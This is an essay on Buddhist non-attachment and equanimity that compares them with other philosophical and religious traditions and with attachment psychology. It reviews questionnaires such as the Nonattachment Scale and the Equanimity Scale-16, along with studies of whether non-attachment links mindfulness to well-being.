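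The suffering of compassion is also supposed to feel different. The fourth-century philosopher Asaṅga writes that bodhisattvas recoil from this suffering at first, but that it fills them with joy once they properly understand it. Śāntideva, an eighth-century author, says the pleasure of helping someone towards nirvana far outweighs the pain. Panaïoti concludes that awakened people find this suffering invigorating.

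He accepts that this changes the usual promise, since "freedom from suffering" no longer means freedom from all suffering. He also admits that Buddhist authors use the same word for both kinds of suffering, and that parts of his account are speculative. Another difficulty is that the joy seems to depend on success. If infinitely many beings are in pain, a bodhisattva will fail to help most of them, at least for a very long time, and it isn't clear why suffering over them would be invigorating.

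Panaïoti's argument is about suffering, but a similar argument applies to equanimity. Some people want another person's pain to stop because it is unpleasant to watch, and they could solve that by leaving the room. A nurse who wants the pain to stop because it is bad for the patient still has that reason once she is calm. If her wish doesn't depend on her own discomfort, she can be equanimous and compassionate at once. But this works only if she is even-minded about her own gains, losses and feelings, and not about whether the patient suffers. Desbordes and colleagues' definition, which covers "all experiences or objects", doesn't make that exception clear.

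### Evenness outside Buddhism

Several other traditions recommend an even mind. Their methods for achieving it vary a lot, and so does the importance they attach to happiness.

The Stoics, whose school began in Athens in about 300 BCE, sought *apatheia*, or freedom from passions such as fear and rage. They thought that every passion contained a false judgement. A man who is terrified of losing his money believes that poverty would be truly bad for him, but the Stoics held that only a bad character could be. If he corrects the judgement, the fear goes. The Roman writer Aulus Gellius describes a Stoic who turned pale during a storm at sea. The man later defended himself by citing Epictetus, who taught that even a wise person flinches but does not agree that something terrible is happening. This closely resembles feeling the first arrow without the second. The Stoics also counted pity as a passion,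 and Seneca's wise man helps people who are crying without crying himself. The Stoics aimed at happiness, but they identified it with virtue, and calm was a by-product.

Epicurus, their contemporary, sought *ataraxia*, or freedom from mental disturbance, by reducing desires. He taught people to keep desires that are natural and easily satisfied, such as the desire for plain food, and to give up those for fame and unlimited wealth. He also tried to argue them out of their fear of death and the gods. His aim was plainly happiness, because he held that the greatest pleasure is to have no pain in the body and no trouble in the mind. The Cyrenaics, a rival school, objected that this is the condition of someone asleep. A critic of cessation might similarly compare it to being under anaesthetic.

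The Pyrrhonists were sceptics who also wanted ataraxia, or tranquillity, but they reached it by suspending belief. Sextus Empiricus, whose *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* is the main source, explains that they had hoped to become calm by finding out the truth. They found equally good arguments on both sides of every question, suspended judgement, and discovered that they were calm anyway. He compares them to the painter Apelles, who couldn't get the foam on a horse's mouth right, threw his sponge at the picture and produced the effect he wanted. Sextus accepts that sceptics still suffer from cold and thirst like everyone else, but says they escape the additional misery of believing that these things are bad by nature.

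In the *Bhagavad Gita*, a Hindu scripture, the warrior Arjuna sees his relatives in the opposing army and pity overcomes him. His charioteer Krishna, who is also God, teaches him *samatva*, evenness in success and failure. Arjuna should do his duty without any claim to the results, surrender his actions to Krishna, and understand that the self is eternal and weapons can't kill it. Krishna promises peace and happiness to people who live like this, but as by-products of a life devoted to God. The story is troubling for anyone who worries about how equanimity affects compassion, because Arjuna's new evenness helps him overcome his pity and fight. Gandhi avoided the problem by reading the battle as an allegory of a struggle inside the heart.

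Christian writers on detachment also rely on surrender to God. Meister Eckhart, a German Dominican who died in about 1328, taught that the soul must empty itself of its own will so that God can fill it. *On Detachment*, which scholars usually attribute to him, compares the outer person to a swinging door and the inner person to its hinge, which stays still. The outer person can grieve, as Christ did, while the inner person remains unmoved. For Eckhart, happiness can only be a by-product. In one sermon, he complains that people who seek God for comfort love him as they love a cow, for its milk and cheese.

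Ignatius of Loyola, who founded the Jesuits in the sixteenth century, used "indifferent" for an attitude he approved of. His *Spiritual Exercises* asks Christians not to prefer health to sickness, riches to poverty or a long life to a short one, except where one would better help them serve God and save their souls. This is very close to decoupling, with the service of God replacing pleasure as the goal. Ignatian indifference prepares a person to make a choice, so it is far from apathy. It does not aim at earthly happiness, although salvation would bring a greater kind.

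In the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic from ancient China, a friend is shocked to find Zhuangzi singing and drumming on a tub after his wife's death. Zhuangzi replies that he grieved at first, but then reflected that her life had come out of a long series of changes and that her death was one more, like the turn of the seasons. He is calm because he takes a wider view, in which the line between gain and loss no longer seems fixed. The same chapter includes the paradox that perfect happiness is without happiness, which suggests that people who chase happiness won't get it.

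For Buddhists, equanimity comes from insight into impermanence and not-self, supported by concentration. Happiness is closer to being the goal than it is for Eckhart or Ignatius, because the Buddhist path aims to end dukkha. A bodhisattva, though, wants to end it for everyone.

The beliefs behind these methods can't all be true. Krishna tells Arjuna to be calm because the self is eternal, and the Buddha teaches that there is no such self to protect. If people have reached the same equanimity from both starting points, neither belief is necessary for it. Or they may have reached different states that look alike from outside. Arjuna, for example, fights his relatives with an even mind, and it is hard to imagine Nyanaponika's compassionate sage doing the same.

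## What does non-attachment give up, and what does it keep?

Arjuna gives up any claim to the results of the battle, but he still tries to win it. Buddhists also need a way to want things without craving them, since a monk who wanted nothing would have no reason to meditate. They call this kind of wanting *chanda*, which translators translate as "wholesome desire", "aspiration" or "enthusiasm".

In Buddhadhamma's *The Buddhist Teachings on Desire*, the Thai monk P. A. Payutto uses two people sweeping a floor to explain the difference between chanda and craving. Sarah likes a clean house, so she enjoys both the sweeping and the clean floor. Harry doesn't care about the floor and sweeps because his mother has promised him sweets. He sweeps carelessly, and would skip it if he could get the sweets anyway. Sarah acts from chanda, because she wants what her action directly brings about. Harry acts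 from craving, which aims at a pleasant experience for himself.

Craving also involves a sense of self, an owner who wants to have things or to be somebody. Chanda is the wish for something to be in good condition, whether a floor, a tree or one's own body. According to Payutto, someone who acts from chanda can fail without distress, because she understands that results depend on causes. She starts to suffer when she worries about what people will think of her failure.

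The example of Harry's sweets is too strict a test of craving by itself. A cleaner who sweeps offices to feed his children may not care about clean offices either, and would gladly take the money without the work, but it would be odd to call that craving. Payutto himself says looking for food to stay healthy is not craving. The cleaner's reason for wanting the money matters more, as does whether his idea of himself depends on getting it.

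The Pali words alone don't settle which wants are craving. In *The Canonical Logic of Prosperity*, Koh (2026) compares Pali and Chinese texts and finds that craving is reactive and possessive, while chanda, another Pali word for desire, is deliberate and ethical. But the canon also uses chanda for sensual desire, and in one discourse the Buddha calls it the root of suffering. For simplicity, Payutto uses the word only for wholesome desire, and the commentaries make a similar distinction between good and bad desire. Koh accepts that the early texts leave open some questions about how people act once attachment has ceased.

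### A parent, an athlete and a saver

Suppose Nadia's daughter leaves medical school to become a baker. Nadia worries, for her daughter's sake, about whether she will earn a living, and helps her draw up a budget. Nadia also dreads telling her friends, but this worry is about herself, because she has talked to them a lot about her daughter becoming a surgeon.

To separate love from craving, Payutto suggests asking whether a person would still love someone who gave them no pleasure or sense of security. He thinks parents generally pass this test, and he uses their love as a benchmark for loving-kindness. But he finds craving mixed in when parents want successful children to be proud of, or can't be fair when their child quarrels with someone else's.

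It is harder to say what Nadia should give up if her daughter falls seriously ill. The Buddha called chanda the root of suffering while talking to a village headman about a parent's fear for a child. The headman's son lived away from home. Every morning the headman sent a man to check on the boy, and he worried until the man came back. The Buddha traced the worry to the headman's chanda for his son.

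Under a mild version of non-attachment, the headman would still love his son and send the man, but would no longer demand that nothing bad ever happen. Under a strict version, he would also give up the thought "my son" and care about the boy as he would about any child. Many parents would rather keep worrying than give up that thought. Payutto leans towards the strict version because he thinks dividing people into the loved and the not-loved still causes suffering.

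For an athlete, praise is more likely to be the problem. Payutto describes people who are happily absorbed in their work until they start to wonder how it compares with other people's. They suffer if praise doesn't come, and if it does, they may want more or miss it years later. Kate, an 800-metre runner, could recognise all of this. If she acted from chanda, she could keep the training, the tactics and her pleasure in running well.

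Winning is a harder case. On Payutto's account, a medal is like a cleaner's wages, which come from an agreement between people and not from the cleaning itself. But trying to beat the other runners is part of racing, and a runner who didn't care about finishing ahead of them wouldn't really be racing. Perhaps Kate can plan for years to win a race, and try as hard as anyone, without needing to win in order to think well of herself. Whether she had managed this would show in how she saw herself in the week after coming fourth.

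In a discourse that Koh quotes, the Buddha advises householders to gather wealth as bees do, until it piles up like a termite mound. But the commentaries list forms of craving that involve looking for things, acquiring them, using them, storing them, and even giving them away to win followers. So two people with the same bank balance may have saved for quite different reasons.

Omar is saving six months' rent in case he loses his job. If he reaches that sum and stops worrying, the plan has worked. If the sum he thinks he needs rises every time he reaches it, he is more like King Mandhātu in Wat Nyanaves' *Buddhist Economics*. Mandhātu had great wealth and power on earth and in heaven, but admitted on his deathbed that his desires were still unfulfilled. But a rising target doesn't prove Omar is clinging, because he may have a new baby to provide for.

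### Attachment in psychology

Psychologists often use "attachment" to mean something good. The British psychiatrist John Bowlby proposed that infants have an inborn tendency to seek closeness to a caregiver when they are distressed. Their early experience affects how they relate to people as adults. As *Mindfulness, Loving-Kindness, and Compassion-Based Meditation Interventions and Adult Attachment Orientations* (2025) explains, people whose caregivers responded inconsistently tend to develop attachment anxiety. They worry about abandonment, brood over their relationships and try very hard to regain closeness. People high in attachment avoidance dislike closeness and suppress their feelings. Secure people are low in both anxiety and avoidance.

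Suppose Ben's partner takes a job abroad for six months. If Ben is anxious, he phones her every evening and fears the relationship is over when she doesn't answer a message. If he is avoidant, he says it's fine and keeps so busy that he doesn't notice he minds. If he is secure, he misses her and trusts that she still loves him. If he is non-attached, he may miss her just as much, but he doesn't insist that the relationship stay as it was.

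Avoidance can look like non-attachment because in both cases the person makes no fuss. But an avoidant person is pushing an unpleasant feeling away, which is also a form of craving. In *Attachment Theory and Attachment Security in Relation to Buddhist Non-Attachment*, the psychologist Shaver argues that what Buddhists call clinging is typical of anxious attachment, not secure attachment. A Buddhist can therefore want children to be securely attached to their parents without contradiction.

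Secure attachment still differs from non-attachment in where an adult's security comes from. Sahdra and Shaver (2013), in *Comparing attachment theory and Buddhist psychology*, find that both traditions value giving and receiving love and discourage anxious clinging and cold aloofness. But in attachment theory, security comes from a mental picture of oneself as someone whom others have reliably loved, while in Buddhist psychology it comes from loosening all fixed pictures of oneself and other people, often through meditation. The secure Ben relies on a belief about himself that a Buddhist would eventually ask him to hold less firmly.

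Non-attachment also covers more than relationships. Shaver includes not clinging to youth, money, self-image or life itself, and he expects people with a history of secure attachments to be unlikely to cling to any of these. He could be wrong, since a man might be secure in his marriage and still dread growing old. Sahdra, who had earlier helped build a questionnaire called the Nonattachment Scale, reports with Shaver that non-attachment and felt security are empirically distinct.

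Being loved may help people let go. Some Buddhists imagine a loving Buddha who accepts them. *The Relationship Between Adult Attachment Orientation and Mindfulness* compares this Buddha to the safe haven that a child finds in a parent. People who feel safe may find it easier to question how they see themselves.

### The argument from impermanence

The Buddhist case for non-attachment in this life has a simple core:

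1. The conditions that people's pleasures depend on change, and nobody fully controls them.
2. Clinging ties a person's happiness to particular conditions.
3. So clinging makes her happiness insecure.

The first premise is hard to deny, although some conditions last a long time, such as a happy marriage of fifty years. "Insecure" means that the couple could lose what they have, not that they will lose it soon. The premise has more force if there is rebirth, because even happiness that lasted until death would not be permanent.

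The second premise is psychological, and it can be compared with research on hedonic adaptation, people's tendency to drift back towards their usual level of happiness after good or bad events. In 1978 the psychologist Philip Brickman and two colleagues compared 22 lottery winners with 22 people who had not won and 29 people paralysed in accidents. The winners were not significantly happier than the people who hadn't won, and they took less pleasure in everyday events such as talking with a friend. The paralysed people were less happy than the other groups, but not as unhappy as one might expect. Brickman's team did not follow anyone over time, so it could not observe adaptation directly.

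Richard Lucas and colleagues later used German surveys that questioned the same people year after year. People grew happier around the time they married and then, on average, returned to roughly where they had started. People who lost their jobs did not recover completely, even after finding new ones, and Lucas also found lasting drops in happiness after disability. The evidence on lottery winners is also more complicated than Brickman's small sample suggested. In Sweden, Erik Lindqvist and colleagues found that large prizes raised life satisfaction for over a decade, though the effect on happiness was smaller.

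These findings help the Buddhist argument less than people sometimes assume. If everyone adapted fully to everything, a person who clung to her job would get over losing it, and her happiness would be fairly secure. The argument is strongest if gains fade and losses last. Marriage and unemployment fit that pattern, but the Swedish prizes don't. None of these researchers measured clinging. To test the second premise properly, a study would have to check whether people who cling more to their jobs suffer more, or for longer, when they lose them.

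Adaptation also does not account for fear before a loss. As far as anyone knows, King Bhaddiya's guards never failed him, but he was still afraid. Clinging can spoil a pleasure through fear of losing it, even if the loss never comes or the person would recover from it quickly.

Showing that attachment makes happiness less secure is not enough to recommend non-attachment. Some people reasonably choose a house on a crumbling cliff for the view, even though a house inland is more secure. The argument also needs the premise that a person who stops clinging can still enjoy her life. If enjoyment disappeared along with craving, many people would keep both and accept the risk.

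The best scientific support for this premise comes from the neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, who distinguish wanting a reward from liking it. They destroyed nearly all of some rats' dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain that many scientists had linked with pleasure. The rats stopped eating and would have starved if nobody had fed them, but they licked their lips as much as ever when they tasted sugar. Berridge and Robinson also argue that people with addictions may want a drug more and more without liking it any more than before.

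This makes the awakened person with the apple more believable, since pleasure and the pull towards it depend on partly different processes in the brain. But it doesn't show that meditation can separate the two in people. The rats also show the danger of getting rid of wanting altogether, since they could enjoy food but would have starved next to it. Buddhists need chanda to motivate people as craving did. Berridge's distinction allows for this, because he separates the sudden pull of a reward from a considered plan to get something, such as Omar's rent fund.

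### Must one want to stop wanting?

Someone who sets out to end all desire seems to need a desire to do so. In 1978 the philosopher John Visvader called this a practical paradox, since a person has to begin giving up her desires by adding another. Herman developed the problem the following year in *A Solution to the Paradox of Desire in Buddhism*. He distinguished ordinary desires, the desire to be rid of them, and a further desire that this effort produces. He argued that all three are desires of the same basic kind, so nobody can get rid of desire by desiring to.

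Herman thought the paradox was useful because a student who sees no way out of it lets go of both the method and the goal, and this letting go is nirvana. He traced the idea to Madhyamaka, a school of Mahayana philosophy, and to Zen. But a reader can follow every step of the argument and still not let go of desire.

Alt, in *There Is No Paradox of Desire in Buddhism*, replied in 1980 that there was no paradox to solve. If someone tells you to jump, you have to bend your knees first, which takes you downwards, but you haven't disobeyed. In the same way, a person can begin by adding a desire and end with none. Satisfying a desire removes it, so if she gets rid of all her other desires, the desire to be rid of them goes too. Alt also complained that Herman never explained what his further desire was for.

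Herman (1980), in *Ah, but there is a paradox of desire in Buddhism*, answered that he had meant a practical difficulty, not a logical one. A desire for a teacher ends when one finds a teacher, but a desire for desirelessness keeps getting in the way of its own fulfillment. He said the further desire was only a symbol of this frustration. He compared it to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's observation that people who pursue pleasure too directly tend to miss it. Sidgwick thought that people should put the aim partly out of sight, not that pursuing it was futile.

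Visvader (1980), in *Reply to Wayne Alt's "There is no paradox of desire in Buddhism"*, rejected the comparison between desiring to give up desire and bending one's knees to jump. An instruction to give up all desires forbids the desire to give them up, whereas an instruction to jump doesn't forbid bending the knees. He instead imagined someone who must get rid of all his tools and can only do it by buying a tool-carrier, which he also puts down once he has carried the tools out. Visvader thought the last desire would be much harder to give up than the carrier, because the student has learned that desiring works and will try to use it again. He thought this was why some teachers used absurd-sounding instructions to shake students out of the habit.

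Alt has the stronger logical argument, because a person who wants to have no wants could still end up with none. But Herman and Visvader describe a real difficulty, since a meditator who keeps checking whether she has become non-attached, and feels pleased with herself when she thinks she has, is craving something new.

Ananda answers this objection in the Pali canon. In Reading Faithfully's *Saṁyutta Nikāya 51.15*, a brahmin, or priest, tells him that it isn't possible to give up desire by means of desire. Ananda asks whether he had wanted to walk to the park before he came, and whether that desire faded when he got there, and the brahmin says yes. A monk's desire for awakening ends in the same way, when he attains it. Alt makes the same point about satisfied desires over two thousand years later.

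Payutto adds that the desire Ananda has in mind is chanda. People should drop craving as soon as it appears, but keep chanda until it has served its purpose. Herman considered calling some desires good and useful, but rejected the idea because he thought Buddhists rejected it. He was wrong, at least about the Pali tradition.

Even craving can be useful. In one discourse, Ananda tells a nun who has fallen in love with him that people can rely on craving to abandon craving. For example, a monk may hear that someone else has become awakened and long to be awakened too. The Buddha once promised his half-brother Nanda the company of heavenly nymphs if he kept up his training. Nanda practised for the nymphs, began to value the practice itself, and eventually became awakened. Payutto warns that this method fails if the person never moves on from the reward. He also says that someone who wants nirvana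 as a pleasant place to live in for ever is craving it, and won't reach it while she does.

Alt ended by hoping that someone would clarify what "desire" means. Webster's later book on desire in the Pali canon starts from the paradox and examines the range of Pali words for desire and desire's positive spiritual value. The most helpful remark on the subject is Visvader's earlier one that "desire" is a technical term for Buddhists, and that an enlightened person will still want to drink tea, go for a walk or help other people.

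### Recent definitions

Psychologists have mostly defined non-attachment by what it leaves out, such as fixation and the pressure to hold on to things or avoid them. Tremblay, Van Gordon and Elander (2024), in *Toward Greater Clarity in Defining and Understanding Nonattachment*, think this puts people off because it makes non-attachment sound like withdrawal and gives them no idea of what to do. They point out that people can practise mindfulness and take courses in it, but non-attachment sounds like something a person either has or lacks.

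Some writers define non-attachment as a set of intentional practices: accepting, letting go, being deeply present, seeing oneself as connected with everything else, and keeping some distance from events and one's reactions to them. They argue that it is compatible with love, because someone who accepts that people change and die can appreciate them as they are. Their main example is post-traumatic stress. A person can't undo what happened to her, but she may be able to change how she responds to her memories.

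The definition is more useful to a therapist than a list of what a non-attached person lacks, but it combines many requirements. Kate could come fourth and be at peace about it without thinking that she is connected with the whole universe. The definition also conflates the practices that lead to non-attachment with the quality they are supposed to produce. It would be strange to call someone non-attached if she had practised acceptance for years and still couldn't bear to lose.

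Ciarrochi, Hayes and colleagues (2026), in *From experiential attachment to nonattachment*, define non-attachment functionally, by what a person does and what guides her behaviour. A non-attached person notices the pull of rewards that society and culture create, such as praise, control, status and a good self-image, but does not act on it automatically. She turns her attention back to her present situation and acts on her values.

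Nadia can use this definition on the day her daughter leaves medical school. She feels an urge to talk her out of it before her own friends find out. She notices that the urge is about status, remembers that she wants her daughter to have a good life, and asks about the bakery. She succeeds even if the urge remains. This ideal is therefore much easier to reach than the end of craving, and researchers could look for it in people's behavior as well as their self-reports.

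The functional definition is also narrower than the Buddha's ideal. He was as concerned about sensual pleasure and bodily pain as about praise, and people can want an apple or mind a toothache without any cultural influence. In his account the craving eventually stops, whereas someone could meet the functional definition while longing for applause every day, as long as she didn't base her decisions on that longing. A Buddhist might consider this a good stage of training.

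The appeal to values has a further problem, because people can cling to their values too. Omar may sincerely value being rich and keep raising his target even after calm reflection. Payutto could answer that chanda must come from wisdom about what is truly beneficial, but then he has to say what that is, which is no longer a question about how Omar relates to his wants. Ciarrochi and colleagues also warn that non-attachment and avoidance can overlap in ways that make distress worse. An avoidant Ben might say he notices his feelings without acting on them, when he is really trying not to feel them.

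## Can questionnaires measure non-attachment and equanimity?

Most of the evidence about non-attachment and equanimity comes from questionnaires, on which people rate how far they agree with statements such as "I can enjoy pleasant experiences without needing them to last forever". If Ben filled one in while his partner was abroad, he would probably report that he was fine. Researchers average the ratings into a score and compare it with happiness, depression or time spent meditating. These comparisons are informative only if the score measures non-attachment rather than a cheerful temperament or a habit of thinking well of oneself.

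### How psychologists test a questionnaire

A reliable questionnaire gives consistent results. If Kate fills one in today and again next month, and nothing much has happened in between, her two scores should be close. Psychologists check this with a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. At 1, people's scores from two occasions (or two questionnaires) lie exactly on a rising straight line when plotted against each other. At 0, they have no straight-line relation, and below 0, one tends to fall as the other rises.

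Answers to the items should also correlate with one another. The usual measure of this internal consistency is Cronbach's alpha, and many researchers look for at least .7. In its simplest form, alpha is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of items and r is their average correlation. If r is .34, seven items give an alpha of .78 and thirty items give .94. So a long questionnaire can have a high alpha even though any two of its items are only weakly correlated.

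Factor structure concerns how many things a questionnaire measures. If people who agree with one item about possessions tend to agree with the others about possessions, but not with items about family, a single score would mix two different things. Factor analysis is a statistical way to find such groups of items, and an item's "loading" is how strongly it is tied to a group. Researchers usually start with an exploratory analysis to see which groups appear, then test whether the same structure fits a new set of people.

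A questionnaire has discriminant validity if it measures something distinct from what existing tests measure. A test of musical talent that correlated at .95 with a hearing test would really be a hearing test. A good test of musical talent should still correlate with related things, such as how well people play, which psychologists call convergent validity. A scale for a Buddhist concept such as non-attachment needs both, because non-attachment should correlate with mindfulness and calm without being identical to either.

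### The Nonattachment Scale

McIntosh and Martin published the Linking Inventory, an early and fairly crude measure of non-attachment, in 1992. As Feng, Krägeloh and colleagues (2016) describe it in *Assessing Mechanisms of Mindfulness*, people imagine, for example, that they have the job, the spouse and the free time they want. They then choose between saying that this will make them very happy and saying that their happiness is up to them. Because it offers only two answers, the inventory is poor at separating people who are slightly attached from people who are very attached.

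Sahdra, Shaver and Brown published the Nonattachment Scale in 2010. They took 135 candidate items from old and new Buddhist writings, and nine experts from the Theravada, Zen and Indo-Tibetan traditions judged how well each fitted their understanding of non-attachment. Devine, Elphinstone and colleagues (2022) report in *Nonattachment Scale (NAS)* that 75 items did well in all three traditions, though other accounts give 72.

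Ordinary Americans' answers determined which of these items were kept. According to *Psychometric Properties of the Spanish Version of the Nonattachment Scale (NAS)* (Feliu-Soler, Soler and colleagues, 2016), 382 students at a Californian university and 511 American adults rated them. The students' answers produced a single factor, on which 32 items had loadings above .40. Two of those items did not load above .40 among the adults, which left 30. The 30 items had an alpha of .94, although the single factor explained only about 35% of the variation in people's answers.

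More than half of the items that the Buddhist experts had approved therefore dropped out for statistical reasons. Most of these described attachment. According to Feng and colleagues, the experts approved 32 such negative items, but only three reached the final scale, one of which is "If things aren't turning out the way I want, I get upset." Nearly all the other items on the final scale describe something good about oneself, so a person who tends to agree with flattering statements will get a high score.

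The items cover many kinds of attachment. Some are about losing pleasures, possessions or people ("I am not possessive of the things I own"), and others are about money, past mistakes and wanting a perfect life. A few seem to measure something other than attachment. Someone who is "often preoccupied by threats or fears" gets a lower score, but a non-attached person living in a war zone could be preoccupied by them too.

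In Sahdra, Shaver and Brown's samples, people with high scores tended to be more satisfied with life, more mindful and more generous, and less materialistic, anxious and depressed. Feliu-Soler and colleagues gave a Spanish version of the questionnaire to several hundred people. Among those who had never meditated, the correlations were large by the standards of psychology: .69 with resilience, −.53 with both depression and stress, and −.47 with anxiety.

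The 2010 results also partly address the worry about Ben. High scorers were lower in avoidant attachment, less likely to feel disconnected from their experiences, and better at identifying their emotions. People who are cut off from their feelings therefore tend to score lower, though an avoidant man could still get a high score.

The link with happiness is harder to interpret, because the scale partly asks about happiness. One item is about being happy almost regardless of what is going on in one's life, and another is about being calm or happy when things go badly. People who agree with these items would probably also report being happy. A seven-item version of the scale leaves out both. In *Living well by letting go*, Elphinstone, Sahdra and Ciarrochi tested it on 504 Americans and Australians and found almost exactly the same correlations as with the full scale, so the two items can't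 be responsible for much of the link. But the short version keeps an item about not letting problems make one "disheartened or demoralized", which overlaps with questions about depression.

The evidence that the scale measures one thing is weaker than its creators' analysis suggested. They sorted the 30 items at random into ten parcels and found that the parcels fitted a single factor. Averaging items into parcels hides differences between them, so Feliu-Soler and colleagues tested the items individually. The fit was poor, at .83 on an index where they wanted at least .90. The seven-item form scored .94 on that index but narrowly missed the cutoff on another.

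Feng and colleagues posted the scale to 4,000 people on New Zealand's electoral roll and got 434 replies. They analysed these with a Rasch model, which ranks items by how hard they are to agree with. Most people should agree with the easy items, and only very non-attached people should agree strongly with the hard ones. After they made some corrections to the scale, the easiest item was moving on when a pleasant experience ends, and the hardest was letting go of regrets.

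The original 30 items did not fit the model. The researchers dropped four of them, including all three negative ones, and merged "slightly" with "moderately" because people did not seem to distinguish the two. Even then, the model fitted only after they combined similar items into eight clusters. Most of the items about pleasures went into one cluster, the two about possessions into another, and three about admitting one's faults into a third. This suggests that non-attachment is a general tendency with exceptions in some areas of life. Omar could cling to his savings and still score well if he were relaxed about his friends and his furniture.

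These changes make little practical difference to most research, because people's scores on the revised and original scales correlated at .93. They matter more to anyone who wants to say exactly what the score means.

### Letting go of a self-image

The Nonattachment Scale has only a few items about how people see themselves, although Buddhists regard attachment to the self as the root of suffering. Whitehead, Bates and colleagues (2018), in *Letting Go of Self*, built a separate questionnaire to measure non-attachment to the self. They wrote 30 items from Buddhist and Hindu sources, added 86 after talking to seven experienced teachers and practitioners, and kept 64 that the experts considered clear and relevant. They gave these to 445 people, and seven items remained after the analysis. A typical one is "I don't get too caught up in the thoughts I have about myself."

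Researchers confirmed in two later samples of psychology students (388 and 338 people) that the seven items measure one thing, after allowing for two pairs of items with very similar wording. Alpha was .84 in the original sample and about .9 in the later ones. Retest reliability was .80, but only 29 people took the questionnaire twice.

The Nonattachment to Self Scale measures a relaxed attitude to one's self-image, not belief in not-self or insight into it. The researchers removed most of the items about the self being an illusion so that people who had never meditated could answer. Someone who believes the self is eternal, as Krishna teaches Arjuna, could therefore get full marks.

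The new score correlated at .71 with the seven-item Nonattachment Scale and at .72 with self-compassion, which is kindness towards oneself when things go wrong. To show that the new score measured something different from either, Whitehead and colleagues compared two statistical models, one that allowed any correlation between the underlying traits and one that fixed it at exactly 1. The second model fit the data clearly worse.

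That test is easy to pass, because two traits with a true correlation of .9 could also pass it in a sample of nearly 400. Better evidence for the scale is that it predicted depression, anxiety and stress when the researchers held general non-attachment constant, and it was the stronger predictor of the two. People who are hard on themselves may suffer more from clinging to a self-image than from clinging to their possessions, which would fit the Buddhist view. But some of the items are about letting go of unhelpful thoughts and not getting caught up in ups and downs, which depressed people find difficult.

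### Two scales for equanimity

Psychologists agree less about how to measure equanimity than about how to measure non-attachment. Juneau's questionnaire, the EQUA-S, has one score for even-mindedness and another for wanting that doesn't depend on pleasure. To test it, university students recruited 265 French adults and left the questionnaire at the participants' homes for a day so that they could answer alone.

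One score measures an even-minded state, with items such as "Whatever happens I remain serene." The other measures "hedonic independence", but every item describes its opposite, so people score lower if they feel a strong pull to quickly get things they want, can't stop doing something they like, or get excited by presents and nice surprises.

The two scores correlate at only .17. This supports the idea that the two qualities are separate, as in the case of Tom, who could calmly eat every dessert on the table, but it also makes it less clear why both should be called equanimity. Juneau suggests that the correlation might be higher among meditators, who train both qualities together.

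For the other questionnaire, described in *Development and Validation of the Equanimity Scale-16* (2020), Rogers and colleagues instead started with 42 items from existing questionnaires on mindfulness and related subjects. They used the answers of 223 adults to cut these to 16. Eight items measure acceptance of experiences, and eight measure non-reactivity, or not acting automatically on whatever one feels. Agreeing with "I notice that I react to whatever pops into my head" lowers a person's score.

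| | EQUA-S: even-minded state | EQUA-S: hedonic independence | Equanimity Scale-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 8 | 6 | 16 |
| What high scorers report | Staying calm under stress | Not getting carried away by pleasant things | Accepting experiences and not reacting automatically |
| Alpha | .81 | .74 | .88 |
| Sex | Men score higher | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Age | No clear relation | Older people score higher (.29) | Older people score slightly higher (.16) |

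Cheever, Cayoun and colleagues, in *Confirmation and Validation of the Equanimity Scale-16 (ES-16)*, gave both questionnaires to 395 adults. Total scores on the two correlated at .63, so they share about 40% of their variation. That is respectable, but low for two questionnaires meant to measure the same thing. The correlation is low partly because a total score makes little sense for the EQUA-S. Someone who is very calm and very greedy can get the same total as someone who is average in both.

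The researchers also disagree about acceptance. Rogers and colleagues treat it as half of equanimity, while Juneau treats it as a prerequisite, because a person can willingly accept a feeling of panic and still panic. A woman who lets herself feel her terror of flying and boards the plane anyway would therefore score low on Juneau's even-mindedness items but could score quite high on Rogers and colleagues' Equanimity Scale-16.

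The distinction between acceptance and non-reactivity may only reflect how the items are worded. All eight acceptance items are worded positively and all eight non-reactivity items negatively, and people often respond differently to positive and negative statements whatever the subject. Cheever and colleagues found that the two sets correlated at .81. After they accounted for what all 16 items shared, the reliability of what remained of non-reactivity was only .03. They recommend using a single total score, which was fairly stable over four weeks.

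Neither questionnaire is good at excluding indifference. Cheever and colleagues note that apathy tends to increase with age, and that some of their older participants might have agreed with certain items because they didn't care. The problem is worse for hedonic independence, because someone who is depressed or hard to please could score high on several of its items. By contrast, an awakened person who was delighted by an apple would lose a point for being excited, even if she didn't crave another.

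Hedonic independence is also supposed to let values and long-term goals guide what people want, but none of the items are about values. People with high scores were less likely to respond to bad events by planning what to do next, though they did report fewer addictive behaviours (r = −.25) and fewer problems with eating (r = −.30). The score may therefore reflect the weakening of desire better than it reflects guidance by values and long-term goals.

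### Does non-attachment link mindfulness to well-being?

Many psychologists think that mindfulness makes people happier partly by making them cling less. In their terms, non-attachment "mediates" the link between mindfulness and well-being. This is close to the Buddhist idea that noticing a feeling tone gives a person the chance not to crave.

A 2022 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier research, combined 41 data sets covering 24,704 people. As the theory predicts, non-attachment accounted for part of the link between mindfulness and well-being, and part of the link between mindfulness and distress. Non-attachment and mindfulness were each associated with well-being even with the other held constant, which is some evidence that they are different things.

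But each data set was cross-sectional: people answered all the questions at about the same time, so the data can't show what came first. Mindfulness may loosen clinging and so make people happier, or happy people may find it easy to let go and pay attention. Researchers who surveyed 223 athletes expected non-attachment to self to come between mindfulness and well-being, but their data fitted slightly better with the two the other way round.

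In *Does mindfulness facilitate letting be?*, Yu, Ng and colleagues (2025), two of whom had worked on the meta-analysis, asked 69 people to report their current state repeatedly for two weeks and collected 2,446 reports. People were less attached and felt better at moments when they were more mindful. But being mindful at one report did not predict being less attached at the next, or feeling better at the one after that.

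The researchers then followed 224 people for two months. The expected pattern appeared again when they used only the answers from the start. But mindfulness at the start did not predict well-being two months later through non-attachment at one month.

These results count against the idea that a mindful moment starts a lasting chain of benefits, at least for people who mostly don't meditate. They don't rule out a short-lived effect, because the 69 people made about 35 reports each, or two to three a day, and several hours usually passed between reports. If noticing a craving at 9:00 helps someone let go of it by 9:05, a report at noon wouldn't show the effect.

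Another explanation for the link at a single moment is that someone in a good mood may give favourable answers to every question, including those about mindfulness and attachment. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need reports taken only minutes apart, or an experiment that made some people more mindful and not others. Until then, the large meta-analysis is good evidence that these qualities go together, but weak evidence that one produces another.

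### Calm by temperament

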